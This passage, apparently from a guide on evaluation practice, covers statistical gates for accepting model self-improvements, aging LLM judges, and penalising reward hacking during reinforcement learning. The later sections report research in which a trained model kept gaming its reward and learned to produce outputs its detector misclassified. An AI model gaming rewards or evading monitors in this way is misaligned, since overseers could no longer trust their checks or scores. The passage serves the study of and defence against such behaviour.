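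Betting half the wealth each time makes the test poor at detecting small gains. Suppose a candidate gains 84 of the hypothetical team's items and loses 56. This 2.8-point gain would be significant in an ordinary paired test, but PACE's wealth would end below 0.01. Smaller bets would suit a promotion decision better.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one such change. TRUST becomes more permissive as it accepts more changes. In the paper's setup of 30 rounds and a 30% budget, the basic allowance is 1% until the first acceptance, 2% after one and 3% after two. A language model can raise or lower the allowance before each test, but the overall limit holds even if its adjustments are wrong.

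They compared five gates on three benchmarks with two models, using 200 validation examples and a separate test set. SGM-H and SGM-B are two versions of the earlier method by Wu and colleagues. These are averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain on test set | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
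| SGM-H | 2.8 points | 0% |
| SGM-B | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

SGM-B accepted no changes, and SGM-H accepted three across all its runs. This is unsurprising with 200 examples, because a strict budget requires many. On average, TRUST gained only about 1 point more than the simple rule of keeping any change that raises the score, and the simple rule did better in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearer benefit was stability. The largest drop during a run averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 5 points with the simple rule.

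TRUST's formal guarantee covers only changes that lose at least 10 points, a far wider margin than most promotion rules should allow. TRUST also raises its acceptance threshold when items have been used before, but it has no way to calculate the size of the increase from data. In one test, removing this increase raised the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement from 10% to 23%.

A strict gate may also stop all progress. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the work of Wu and colleagues, accepts that its gate may refuse changes indefinitely. None of these methods can detect gaming. If the score comes from a judge, they show only that the judge's score really rose, so a team should use its error budget on the objective measure.

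### When the judge changes or ages

Scores from an updated judge can't be compared directly with old ones, so a team should save the outputs of every model version it promotes. When it changes judges, it can grade the saved outputs with both judges to see how much of any shift in scores comes from the new one. It should then start a new series of scores and measure the new judge's error rates from scratch.

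A judge that stays the same can become less accurate as the models it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used three training methods to train three models to pick the correct answer from a pair. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on maths answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. The retrained judges mostly did worse on the older answers, so the newer ones weren't simply harder to grade.

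The retrained judges could still replace the old ones with little loss of accuracy. On older answers, they were between 3.3 points less accurate and 2.1 points more accurate than judges trained on those answers. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers often gave a better balance than starting again. All the answers came from models released by early 2025, and the judges had at most 24 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current frontier judges.

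Singh and colleagues also found that accuracy on the maths problems fell by up to 10.2 points when the questions were new to the judge. If a team replaces its test items to prevent leaks, a fine-tuned judge may therefore be less accurate on the replacements. The team has to measure the judge's errors on the new items as well as on the new candidate.

A judge can also lose its value because developers build it into their systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, gives an extreme example. If evaluators define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 gets a perfect score. The essay accepts that using a judge inside a system can bring real improvements that people confirm. But it argues against relying on an agreement study done before developers adopted the judge, and recommends checking the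 judge against fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle.

The hypothetical team could treat each new generation of candidates as one cycle, and 200 trusted labels per version would again be a reasonable sample.

### Training against the detector

A team with a good detector for gaming may want to use it in training, by reducing the reward whenever it flags an output. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on coding, medical chat and short biographies. The detectors on the coding task were a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With simple penalties from either detector, most runs still ended in gaming, and the model learned to produce outputs that the detector misclassified.

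A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. The model could learn the pattern in a real detector's errors, which the simulated detectors' random errors lacked.

Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed gaming more but were more likely to teach the model to evade detection. Including easier problems also reduced gaming. On the other two tasks, some interventions based on these findings brought gaming down to its level before training. Training against a detector can therefore work, but on the coding task, closing the loophole improved the model's performance far more than the simple penalties did, so a team that finds a flaw in its reward should fix it before training against a detector.

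After a team trains a model against a detector, a drop in alarms could mean that the model produces fewer gamed outputs or that the detector now misses more of them. The team needs other evidence to tell which. Suppose the detector caught 80% of gamed outputs before training and flags 5 of 1,000 outputs afterward. If it still catches 80%, about 6 of the 1,000 are gamed. If the model has learned to avoid it and it now catches only 5%, about 100 are gamed.

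Choosing checkpoints by their alarm counts has a similar effect, as does showing flagged outputs to the people who write the prompts. A team that wants to use a detector in development therefore needs another one for promotion decisions, preferably one that makes different errors. Each time the team sends a candidate back because of the second detector, it reveals some information about that detector too, so it should count these rejections and replace the detector from time to time.

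*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that human judgment is the one safeguard developers can't build into a system. This is true of a new judgment on a new output, but not of human ratings in general, as OpenAI's reliance on user ratings for GPT-4o showed. Human labels stay independent only if the team doesn't train on the labels it uses for promotion decisions.
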